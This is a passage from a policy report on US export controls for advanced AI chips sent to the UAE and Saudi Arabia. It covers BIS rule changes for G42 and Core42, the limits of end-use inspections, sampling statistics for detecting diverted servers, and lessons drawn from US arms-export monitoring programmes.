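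The move by itself would have ended the chip licences for every buyer in the UAE. BIS avoided this by naming the UAE in the licence requirement, so that the old rule survived the change of group, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains. It then exempted deliveries whose ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and end users all appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. The list has three classes:

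| Approved entities | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None given |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None given |

The government class excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors. BIS does not name the agencies, but the Emirati security services presumably qualify. An outsider worried that the host state might misuse chips must therefore consider that the state is allowed to receive them directly.

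The American companies mainly saved time. They had needed licences for chips in their own Emirati data centers, and getting one could take months, according to Hindustan Times.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, still needs licences, but BIS intends to review applications involving it favourably. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. For companies that want STA, BIS says it will consider their ability to comply and their track record, but it does not say what evidence they must supply.

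The approved entities resemble validated end users, but BIS let them receive chips without a licence and without any of the duties it published for such users in 2024. The rule does not require G42 to keep an inventory for BIS, report on it or accept reviews. G42 isn't eligible for licence exception STA, so that exception's conditions don't apply either. BIS may have obtained promises to do these things privately or through the agreement between the governments, but outsiders can't rely on promises they haven't seen.

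Two details of the list make outside checks harder. BIS left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank, so outsiders cannot tell from the list which buildings should contain the chips. BIS also requires approval only for the ultimate consignee and the end users. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* notes that purchasers and intermediate consignees need not be on the list. A trading company in Dubai could buy servers for G42, or store them in transit, when they are easiest to divert, without being on the list.

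The requirement that all end users be approved probably does not cover G42's cloud customers, because they rent computing power and never take delivery of a chip.

BIS also loses information from licence applications for chips, which would have shown who wanted the chips and how many before they left the United States. It expects about 50 fewer applications a year for the UAE across all goods, and estimates the saving at 25 hours of work and $950. Export filings still show quantities, but usually too late for BIS to refuse a shipment.

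### The duties that remain

Approval does not remove the restrictions in Part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who will use an item and for what. An exporter that knows G42 will pass a server to a barred Chinese company needs a licence, even though G42 is on the list.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for data centers that serve Chinese customers above its threshold. This requirement is also in Part 744, so it applies to G42 and the other approved entities. Exporters must warn recipients of the requirement in advance and tell them to follow BIS's guidance on screening customers, according to National Law Review. BIS can also require a licence by notifying a party that certain chips present an unacceptable risk of such use. This lets BIS reimpose control on a particular shipment without changing the UAE's status.

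The threshold leaves room for some Chinese customers. If all of G42's first 35,000 chips were H100s, they would total about 553 million units on BIS's measure, and the limit of 12 million would be about 2% of that. The share would be smaller for Blackwell chips, which score higher. G42 could rent that much capacity to Chinese companies without a licence under the new rule, unless a private condition forbids it.

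BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share resources over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing customers among its buildings. To check compliance, an auditor would need customer records from every linked site, including any outside the UAE.

### The April 2027 deadline

The approval of G42 and Core42 is temporary, but lawyers give different dates for its end. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a deadline of 10 April 2027 for the two to become US companies, while the published rule gives 6 April, both in BIS's introduction and in the note to its list. The April 6 date is 270 days after the rule took effect, the period that Akin and Squire Patton Boggs also give. Skadden may have worked from an earlier version.

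The introduction and the note differ on a more important point. In the introduction, BIS says that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they fail to become US companies by the deadline. Under the note, which is part of the regulation itself, the authorisation expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no mention of becoming a US company. On a literal reading of the note, G42 could move to Delaware in March and still lose its status in April if BIS did nothing. BIS presumably intends to issue a notice in that case.

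Nobody outside the government seems to know what "U.S. companies" means here. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. An intermediate option would be to put the sensitive business under American control with a separate board. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said Emirati officials had indicated in 2026 that G42 planned to become mostly owned by US investors. In November G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements. The Commerce Department did not respond to EnterpriseAM's questions.

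Giving G42 a registered office in Delaware would not change who holds the administrator passwords in Abu Dhabi. Majority American ownership might, if the new owners appointed the managers and could send in their own auditors. American investigators with a warrant can also demand data that US companies hold abroad, so they would have a new way to obtain G42's logs if it became a US company. Emirati law could still obstruct them, and the staff who would have to produce the logs live in the UAE.

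That access would hurt part of G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they will keep legal control of the work they run on its computers. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer. G42 therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the weakest definition of a US company. That definition would also give outsiders the least new evidence.

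According to EnterpriseAM, one interpretation is that Washington wanted a checkpoint in case problems arose, such as American technology reaching China. BIS could use the deadline to demand an inventory, customer records and an independent audit before renewing the approval. If it renewed the approval as part of a wider trade bargain instead, the deadline would produce no new information about the chips. Letting the approval expire would also have limited effect, because it would stop new licence-free deliveries but the rule would not require G42 to return chips it had already received.

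### Whether the 2025 conditions still apply

Chips that G42 has received without a licence since July carry no licence conditions. They are also exempt from the ceiling of 35,000, so G42 can buy as many as suppliers will sell it until the approval ends. A supplier that has not finished delivering the 2025 order could presumably send the rest without a licence too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters more generally to check whether they can restructure existing licensed shipments to use the new status.

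It is less clear whether the conditions still apply to chips that arrived under a licence before 10 July. It seems more likely that they no longer bind G42 for as long as it could receive the same chips without a licence, because a condition arguably depends on the need for a licence. If the old conditions survived, G42 could have two identical servers in one rack but have to report on only one. The opposing argument is that the conditions were part of the permission under which the chips left the United States, and BIS did not cancel them in the July rule. Even if the conditions no longer bind G42, violations from before July would remain violations.

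This assumes that the requirements were ordinary licence conditions. The Commerce Department might instead have put some of them in a separate agreement with G42, which could outlast the licence. That would also explain why BIS omitted them from the July rule. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case without seeing the documents.

If the conditions have lapsed, Al Kaissi's promise to keep the Regulated Technology Environment matters more. Switching off the logs might have violated the EAR before July, but now it might only break that promise, and G42 might have no duty to tell BIS.

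According to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), the UAE became the first Arab country in Country Group A:5 in July 2026, so Saudi Arabia did not gain the same status. Humain is not an approved entity and still needs licences for advanced chips. The ceiling and conditions of its 2025 approval should therefore still apply, and BIS can ask how Humain has used its existing chips before approving more.

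In October 2026, Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia through an 84-megawatt computing plan, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). BIS can demand the customer's name as part of a licence application, but a model developer or journalist would have to ask Humain.

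## End-use checks by the US Commerce Department

BIS can send someone to check what became of an exported item, a visit officials call an end-use check. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, defines it as an on-site verification of whether a party to a transaction is a reliable recipient of American goods. The State and Defense Departments check exported weapons under separate programmes, Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry. Visiting a data center in the Gulf is valuable because BIS does not have to rely entirely on what the operator chooses to report.

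### Before and after shipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts a pre-license check while it is considering a license application, to establish that the buyer is genuine. It conducts a post-shipment verification after the goods have left the United States, to find them and see how the buyer is using them. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 54 pre-license checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), so the goods were already abroad in nearly every case.

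As long as chip exports to G42 and Core42 need no license, BIS has no reason to run pre-license checks on them. It can still carry out post-shipment verifications there, since it may select unlicensed exports as well as licensed ones. BIS could visit Humain's sites before approving more chips and again after delivery.

### How a check works

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest public account of the end-use check process. It examines checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

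To start a check, an export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes some for a visit. Specialists do much of this by hand, using spreadsheets drawn from millions of shipping records. A senior BIS official compared it to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS has a guide to which shipments deserve priority, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One specialist looked at shipments 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had already criticised the lack of defined procedures in 2020.

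Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The person who will travel then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government, which may refuse. A data center operator would therefore often know that inspectors were coming.

The specialist also tries to obtain documents from the exporter, such as the licence with all its conditions, the air waybill, the invoice and pictures of the product. The inspector can't check compliance with a condition that BIS left out of the licence. Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the reviewing departments had agreed on, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licences, and said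 that those conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the transaction.

Export control officers posted abroad by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out about 88% of its end-use checks in fiscal 2025. Special agents from the United States make some of the other visits, often under a scheme described in the bureau's *Sentinel Program* (2015). On site, the visitor confirms that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as declared. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend reading the serial numbers on a random sample of devices and comparing them with the operator's inventory and the numbers reported to BIS.

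The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The recipient is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Add the party to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
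| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company | Add the party to the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List |

Supervisors often make decisions with little evidence. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that in 111 of them, specialists had left shipping records or evidence from the visit out of the case system. When the auditors asked, the specialists could supply more documents for 79 checks. For seven checks, they could not find any supporting documents, not even the trip report.

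### The Unverified List and other consequences

The Unverified List is a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. According to JD Supra, BIS can list a party only if the reason it could not do so was outside the US government's control. Under the EAR, exporters cannot use licence exceptions for a listed party. Before exporting goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement from the party agreeing to follow the rules and cooperate with checks.

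This is much milder than the Entity List, and it might not interrupt deliveries to G42, which currently need neither a licence nor a licence exception. To stop them, BIS would probably have to withdraw G42's approval or put it on the Entity List.

BIS has used the Unverified List sparingly. In fiscal 2022 it listed none of the parties from the 29 Russia-related checks that it rated unverified, and in fiscal 2023 it listed 8 of 65. One company did not answer the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. BIS also never added 15 of the unverified parties to its internal watch list, and it took 706 days to add one of the others.

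An unfavorable rating takes longer to have consequences. It should produce a lead for a special agent, but agents already handled an average of 23 cases each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work typically have 6 to 10. The Inspector General's office notes that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. By then, a diverted AI server could have been in the wrong data center for most of its useful life.

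### Officers and posts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never had many people abroad. An older BIS web page lists nine officer positions in seven cities: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in New Delhi, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai and Istanbul. BIS told the Inspector General that it had 11 officers and one analyst in ten locations in fiscal 2022 and 2023, three of them established in 2022. Emergency funding related to the war in Ukraine paid for officers in Finland and Taiwan, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023).

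By mid-2025 BIS had 12 officers abroad, having added posts in Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei to the seven older ones. BIS called this "far too few". Each officer also covers nearby countries, and agents from the United States visit places that no officer covers. BIS has no post in Saudi Arabia, so an officer from Dubai would probably handle a visit to Humain.

The number of checks has nonetheless risen:

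| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | Not given | GAO |
| 2023 | 1,509 | Not given | GAO |
| 2024 | More than 1,440 | 60 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | Bureau of Industry and Security |

If 12 officers carried out 88% of the 2025 checks, they averaged about 135 each. That leaves less than two working days per check, including travel and the report. This may be enough time to discover that a trading company's address is an empty flat, but it is very little time to inspect a hall with thousands of servers.

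The checks also cover only a tiny share of exports. BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification over fiscal 2020 to 2024, or roughly one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS objected to this kind of comparison in its reply to the audit on Russia, since most American exports are outside its authority and many others, such as farm goods, do not merit a security check. The objection is fair, and BIS's coverage would look better if measured against shipments of controlled goods to risky buyers.

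The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 verifications in China were still open in BIS's system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and the other 76 had stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS's managers learned of this from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to look up each check. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations and said it was working on them.

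### The share that fail

The best public figures on results come from the audit on Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS counted the last two groups, nearly 20% of the total, as "non-favorable" and cited this share as evidence that the checks work.

Only 38 checks, or about 6%, found signs of a violation. In another 94, the officer could not finish the check, possibly because a smuggler had vanished or a legitimate firm had moved offices. The percentages do not measure how often buyers in general break the rules, because specialists picked these shipments for looking suspicious. They also do not measure how many of the 544 favorable ratings were wrong.

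BIS did not break down the 2025 total by rating. Since August 2025, a law has required it to report to Congress each year on end-use checks involving companies on the Entity List and the Military End User List, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). G42 is an approved recipient and is on neither list, so those reports would probably omit any checks on it.

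### Money and staff

BIS's annual funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO found that 104 of the 182 added positions went to a new office for foreign technology in American supply chains, work that has little to do with exports. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. About 9% of all BIS positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

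GAO also found that BIS had last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and could not show the model behind its more recent staffing estimates. Commerce agreed with GAO that BIS should write a long-term workforce plan, but said in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. BIS rejected the Inspector General's advice to work out how many risky shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush.

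It is unclear whether BIS has lost staff since then. In a letter of 29 July to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited GAO in writing that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked how many employees had left BIS itself. BIS reports "a major ramp-up in Export Enforcement personnel" in 2026. Both could be true if the losses were elsewhere in the department.

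Warren also wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, although she refers to four additions in 2026 in one of her questions. If the first claim is right, no company that failed an end-use check in those nine months went onto the list.

The administration requested $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal 2026, including money for 18 more officers abroad, and Congress provided $235 million. For fiscal 2027, the administration wants $450 million and 40 more officers (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). The request would also pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*).

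Lutnick defended the request before House appropriators in April and said the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He also argued that its investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Torres Trade Law. Congress does not seem to have made a final decision on the request. However, the Inspector General's auditors noted in May that Congress had recently provided money specifically for hiring export control officers, though the auditors did not say how many.

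At the 2025 pace, 40 more officers would carry out about 5,400 more checks a year. That would be ample for frequent visits to every large AI data center in the Gulf, if BIS assigned the officers there. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full $450 million would close the gap, and propose that accredited private auditors do some of the inspections.

### How many chips to look at

An inspector cannot examine every chip in a large data center, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Take a site that should hold the full 35,000 chips of G42's or Humain's first approval. Suppose a share *p* of them is missing and the inspector tries to find *n* chips picked at random from the list. The chance that every one of the *n* is present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

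chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, the chance that the first chip an inspector checks is present is 0.9, the chance that the first two are both present is 0.81, and the chance that the first 29 are all present is about 0.047. A sample of 29 therefore has a slightly more than 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. For the same probability, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 if 1% are missing and about 600 if 0.5% (175 chips) are missing.

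The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the site, because what matters is the share of chips missing. A sample of 29 would work equally well among 350,000 chips. Small samples can therefore detect large thefts at very large sites, but they would probably miss a theft of only a small share. Eight-chip servers usually travel whole, so it is sensible to sample servers. A site with 35,000 chips would have 4,375 servers, and an inspector would need to look for 95% of them to have a 95% chance of detecting that one was missing.

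Time is also a constraint. At five minutes per server, a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, more than an officer with 135 checks a year can normally spend on one.

The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the servers that should be there and chooses which ones to check, because an operator who made the choice would pick servers that were present. It also assumes that staff cannot carry servers from one hall to the next ahead of the inspector. Most importantly, it assumes that the inspector can prove each sampled item is genuine.

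The formula can account for that last assumption. If somebody has replaced every missing server with a replica, and the inspector's test exposes a replica with probability *q*, the chance of finding a problem becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With 10% of the servers replaced and a test that works half the time, a sample of 29 has only a 77% chance of finding a problem, and the inspector needs to sample 59 to get back to 95%. If the test is reading a sticker and the sticker is a perfect copy, *q* is zero, and the inspector could read all 4,375 stickers and find nothing.

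### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun in a federal court in New York. Liaw was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. BIS, whose agents co-led the investigation, says in its annual report that the three are accused of conspiring to export the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

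No court appears to have ruled yet on the allegations, including those about the replica servers and the false law firm assistant. But the alleged method is plausible whatever the verdict, because stickers are cheap and an inspector with a list of serial numbers will naturally look for matching stickers.

If the allegations are true, they also suggest that inspections make smuggling somewhat harder. Smugglers who expected no inspection would not have needed to build, label and place the dummies, and each of those steps required people who might reveal the scheme.

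Before the visit, Avellar and Grunewald would improve the inspection by having the operator send its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors would check these people against the list, which might have exposed the false assistant. They would then pick the servers themselves, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and test whether the equipment works.

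Inspectors can detect hollow replicas of servers by testing them. A busy GPU server draws several kilowatts and gives off the same amount as heat, so a row of silent, cold machines would be suspicious. Inspectors can also read the electricity meters. Electric heaters hidden in the cases could fake the power use, but inspectors could find them by opening a few servers.

The strongest test is to have the chip sign a random number with its private key. The inspector generates the number on the spot, so a previously recorded answer would not work. The signature shows that a genuine chip answered, but not that it was the chip in front of the inspector. If the real chip is in China and a dummy has taken its place, a small computer inside the dummy could send the number to the real chip over the internet and return its answer. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from the network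 before the test.

These tests use existing technology, but they require time, technical skill and an operator willing to let inspectors unplug working machines, which paying tenants will dislike. A reasonable compromise is to read many serial numbers and run the full test on a small random sample of those servers. If 10% of the servers have been replaced by dummies, fully testing 29 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and each tested machine is out of service for perhaps an hour.

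### What a clean check proves

In BIS's system, a favorable rating means that the recipient is using the item in full compliance with the rules. One visit rarely supports that conclusion. If an inspector properly tests 29 randomly chosen servers out of 4,375 and finds all of them genuine, the result is good evidence that fewer than about 10% were missing that day. But if 100 servers were missing, the inspector would have only about an even chance of noticing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) states in its subtitle that post-shipment verification "provides limited assurance" of proper use.

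A clean check is also mainly evidence of where the chips are, and it provides little evidence about who uses them remotely or whether weights have been copied. The officer may learn something about who is in control from the names on the doors and from who gives the staff orders.

An end-use check covers only the buildings that the officer visited. Avellar and Grunewald write that international nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 partly because they concentrated on the facilities they already knew about. BIS's public list does not give G42's addresses. Unless BIS knows all of them, a clean check at one campus would not rule out that G42 had sent chips to another.

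How long a check remains good evidence depends on how easily the hardware can be moved. Post-shipment verifications can come a year or more after delivery, and a favorable rating requires no follow-up, so an operator that passes may not be inspected again for a long time. Without seals, cameras or unannounced return visits, a clean check on a liquid-cooled rack is probably still good evidence a few weeks later, because many people would notice the rack's removal. A clean check on an air-cooled server could be out of date by the next morning, because the server is much easier to remove and ship.

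## How the United States monitors the arms it exports

The United States already monitors exports of its most sensitive weapons, including some missiles and night vision devices, more strictly than BIS monitors chips. American officials abroad check every serial number once a year and inspect the buildings where buyers keep the weapons. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both buy arms under this system. Between fiscal 2015 and 2021, the Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two countries, most of it weapons and services they had bought, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022).

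### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

A foreign buyer can get American weapons in two ways. In a commercial sale, it buys from the manufacturer, which needs a State Department licence. In a government-to-government sale, it signs an agreement with the US government, which supplies the weapons. The administration must notify Congress before certain sales of both kinds, but it usually keeps the commercial notices from the public to protect market-sensitive information, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

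The State Department monitors commercial sales through Blue Lantern, a programme that dates from 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, monitors government-to-government sales through Golden Sentry, which its Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs. Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, which Congress added in 1996, is the legal basis for both programmes. It requires an annual report to Congress on the monitoring, including its costs and staff numbers, according to the U.S. Code (2020).

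The law requires "reasonable assurance", "to the extent practicable", that recipients are complying with the conditions on use, transfer and security. This is a lower standard than the high degree of confidence in Avellar and Grunewald's definition of verification.

Blue Lantern works much like BIS's end-use checks. Under the program, the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls compares the parties to a licence application with a watch list of about 295,000 names and selects some cases for closer review. It can check a buyer before granting the licence, after granting it but before shipment, or after delivery. An ambassador can assign the visit to the embassy's military staff.

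Golden Sentry relies on military offices at US embassies, whose staff deal with the buyer's armed forces all year. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual, sets out two levels of monitoring:

| | Routine | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Items | All government-to-government arms, unless DSCA decides otherwise | Items that DSCA designates as especially sensitive |
| Before delivery | No special inspection | For most items, US inspectors certify the storage site, and the supplying agency sends DSCA the serial numbers |
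| After delivery | At least one check per quarter in each country, often during other business | An annual inventory by serial number and an inspection of the storage site |

Routine monitoring can be as simple as an officer noticing American helicopters in a hangar while at the base for a meeting. Enhanced monitoring involves checklists and tamper-evident seals. One officer told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile itself if a seal was broken.

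In May 2026 DSCA tightened the criteria for enhanced monitoring and required a general, an admiral or a senior civilian to endorse each proposal. Under its *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), officials must consider whether losing an item would expose critical military technology or compromise encrypted communications, and whether terrorists could easily carry and hide it.

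DSCA also sends its own teams to assess both the embassy office and the buyer. Ninety days before a visit, DSCA tells the embassy office which weapons the team wants to see, and the office tells the buyer that a visit is coming. If intelligence or other reports suggest a violation, DSCA can order a separate inspection at shorter notice.

### What the checks find

In fiscal 2025 the State Department opened more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The department rated 27% of the closed cases unfavorable. The share was more than 40% in fiscal 2019 and more than a third in fiscal 2024, according to the same firm's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

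| Region | Share of checks opened, 2025 | Unfavorable, 2024 | Unfavorable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 16.7% | 50% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 55.3% | 33% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 36.2% | 23% |
| Europe | 37% | 41.4% | 22% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 40% | 10% |

The regional rates vary a lot because some regions have few checks. The Middle East had about 20 (5 percent of 390), so one more bad result there would move its rate by about five points. That rate also covers the whole region, so it is poor evidence about the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

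An unfavorable rating does not necessarily mean that the goods were diverted. The most common cause in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in 9 they could not confirm that the buyer existed. BIS would probably have rated many of these "unverified", so it is fairer to compare the State Department's unfavorable rate with the nearly 20% of BIS's Russia-related checks that were either unfavorable or unverified. Like BIS, the State Department chooses suspicious cases to check, so its rate does not apply to buyers in general.

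GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) gives the fullest public account of Golden Sentry's results. In February 2025, DSCA's tracker listed 158 possible violations of arms agreements. The State Department, which is responsible for investigating them, had closed 105. The other 53 were still open, including 23 that had been open for more than three years. The tracker had no information on the status or findings of the investigation for 76 of the 158 incidents.

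GAO's examples are more troubling than the totals. DSCA had recorded that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the tracker showed the case as closed in 2024. DSCA also had the missile's serial number, which could have helped an investigator identify it, but the State Department official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated the case. Another official did not remember an alleged transfer of a US military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, although that case was still open.

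### American weapons in Yemen

In 2015 a Saudi-led coalition, with the UAE as its main partner, went to war in Yemen against the Iranian-backed Houthis. In 2019 CNN reported that the coalition had given American-made weapons to militias, including fighters linked to al Qaeda, in breach of its agreements with Washington, and that some of the weapons had reached Iranian-backed forces. Local commanders and analysts told CNN that Saudi Arabia and the UAE used the weapons to buy the loyalty of militias and tribes, according to Ednews' *Who are selling US-made weapons to al Qaeda-linked fighters*, which republished the investigation.

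Shephard Media reported that CNN's footage showed American mine-resistant vehicles that the coalition no longer held. The vehicles were probably subject only to routine monitoring, since DSCA's summary report for routine checks covers armoured combat vehicles and other military vehicles. An officer who visits a base once a quarter without counting the vehicles is unlikely to notice that one is gone.

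The Pentagon said it investigated promptly whenever it received credible evidence, and the State Department said it was seeking more information. A State Department spokesperson pointed out that armies lose equipment in battle, which would be an innocent explanation for some of the vehicles.

GAO later examined whether the two governments had used American weapons for unauthorised purposes, such as attacks on civilians. Several reports had found that airstrikes and other attacks by the two governments caused extensive civilian harm. GAO found that the Defense Department had reported no incidents of possible unauthorised use and that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any. Defense officials said they lacked guidance on what to report.

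Dubai's smugglers are poor evidence of what the Emirati state would do with AI chips, but the Yemen case is directly relevant. If CNN was right, the governments that signed the promises broke them, for political reasons rather than money. The circumstances were unusual, since both countries were at war and arming local allies against a common enemy, and lending computing power to a Chinese company would be a very different decision. Even so, a signed assurance might not outweigh a strong state interest.

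### Overdue inventories in Ukraine

Ukraine had strong reasons to cooperate with American inspectors, but the inventories still fell far behind. The US embassy in Kyiv was closed from February to May 2022, according to Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024). That October the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) reported that the department could not follow its own monitoring policy with so few Americans in the country. Inspectors worked from a partner country instead, where one location had a single inspector for several logistics hubs. Small teams returned to Ukraine in November 2022, but department policy barred them from the front, where many of the weapons soon went.

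By June 2023, serial-number inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion (59%) of the $1.699 billion of weapons under enhanced monitoring, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024). The overdue weapons were not necessarily missing. The auditors did not examine whether anyone had diverted them, Task & Purpose noted, but warned that high rates of overdue inventories "may increase the risk of theft or diversion", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements*.

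In 2022 DSCA began to let governments in war zones do their own counts of the weapons. Under the current rules, an American official checks every serial number before the weapons enter the zone. The recipient's staff can then scan barcodes and send in the records. DSCA's database marks these entries "Observed by Partner Nation" to distinguish them from American inspections. BIS could usefully mark self-reported inventories from data center operators in the same way.

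By December 2024, DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) had found "significant improvements". The Intercept (2025) links them to more staff and expanded monitoring. Self-reporting probably contributed too, but it is weaker evidence.

In Israel, by contrast, the share of items under enhanced monitoring for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69% before the Gaza war to 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed a shortage of staff and wartime conditions. Inventories seem to depend at least as much on the number of inspectors and their access as on the buyer's goodwill.

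### The arms programmes as a model for chips

Arms buyers consent to inspection as part of the sale. In a 2007 memo, DSCA gave a standard clause in which the purchaser agrees "to permit scheduled inspections or physical inventories" on request and to make its inventory records available. BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE contains no such clause, but BIS could require G42 to accept one before renewing the company's approval in April 2027.

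The clause would be weaker for chips because a company such as G42 can promise access only to its own buildings, while the buyer in a government-to-government arms sale is a state that also controls visas and entry to the sites. Even a state's agreement doesn't guarantee entry. Several embassy offices told GAO that security concerns or limits imposed by the buyer had kept them away from weapons stores. An operator with 90 days' notice of a "scheduled" inspection would also have time to bring servers back or prepare replicas.

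Serial inventories would work well for exported chips. The supplying agency sends the serial numbers to DSCA before shipment, so the inspector's list does not come from the buyer. Nvidia and the server builders could send BIS the same information. At five minutes per server, a full count of the 4,375 servers in a 35,000-chip site would take about 365 hours, or nine working weeks. That is too long for BIS's travelling officers, but one person assigned to the site could do it. Because staff regularly remove faulty servers, that person would need an up-to-date record of repairs. The arms programme already requires agencies to tell DSCA when an item goes for repair and when it comes back.

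The Defense Department also bars the transfer of most enhanced-monitoring weapons to a storage site that its inspectors have not certified. An equivalent rule for chips would require an American official to inspect the data hall, its power supply and its locks before any chips left the factory. BIS would also have to record the site's address, which it left blank for G42 and Core42.

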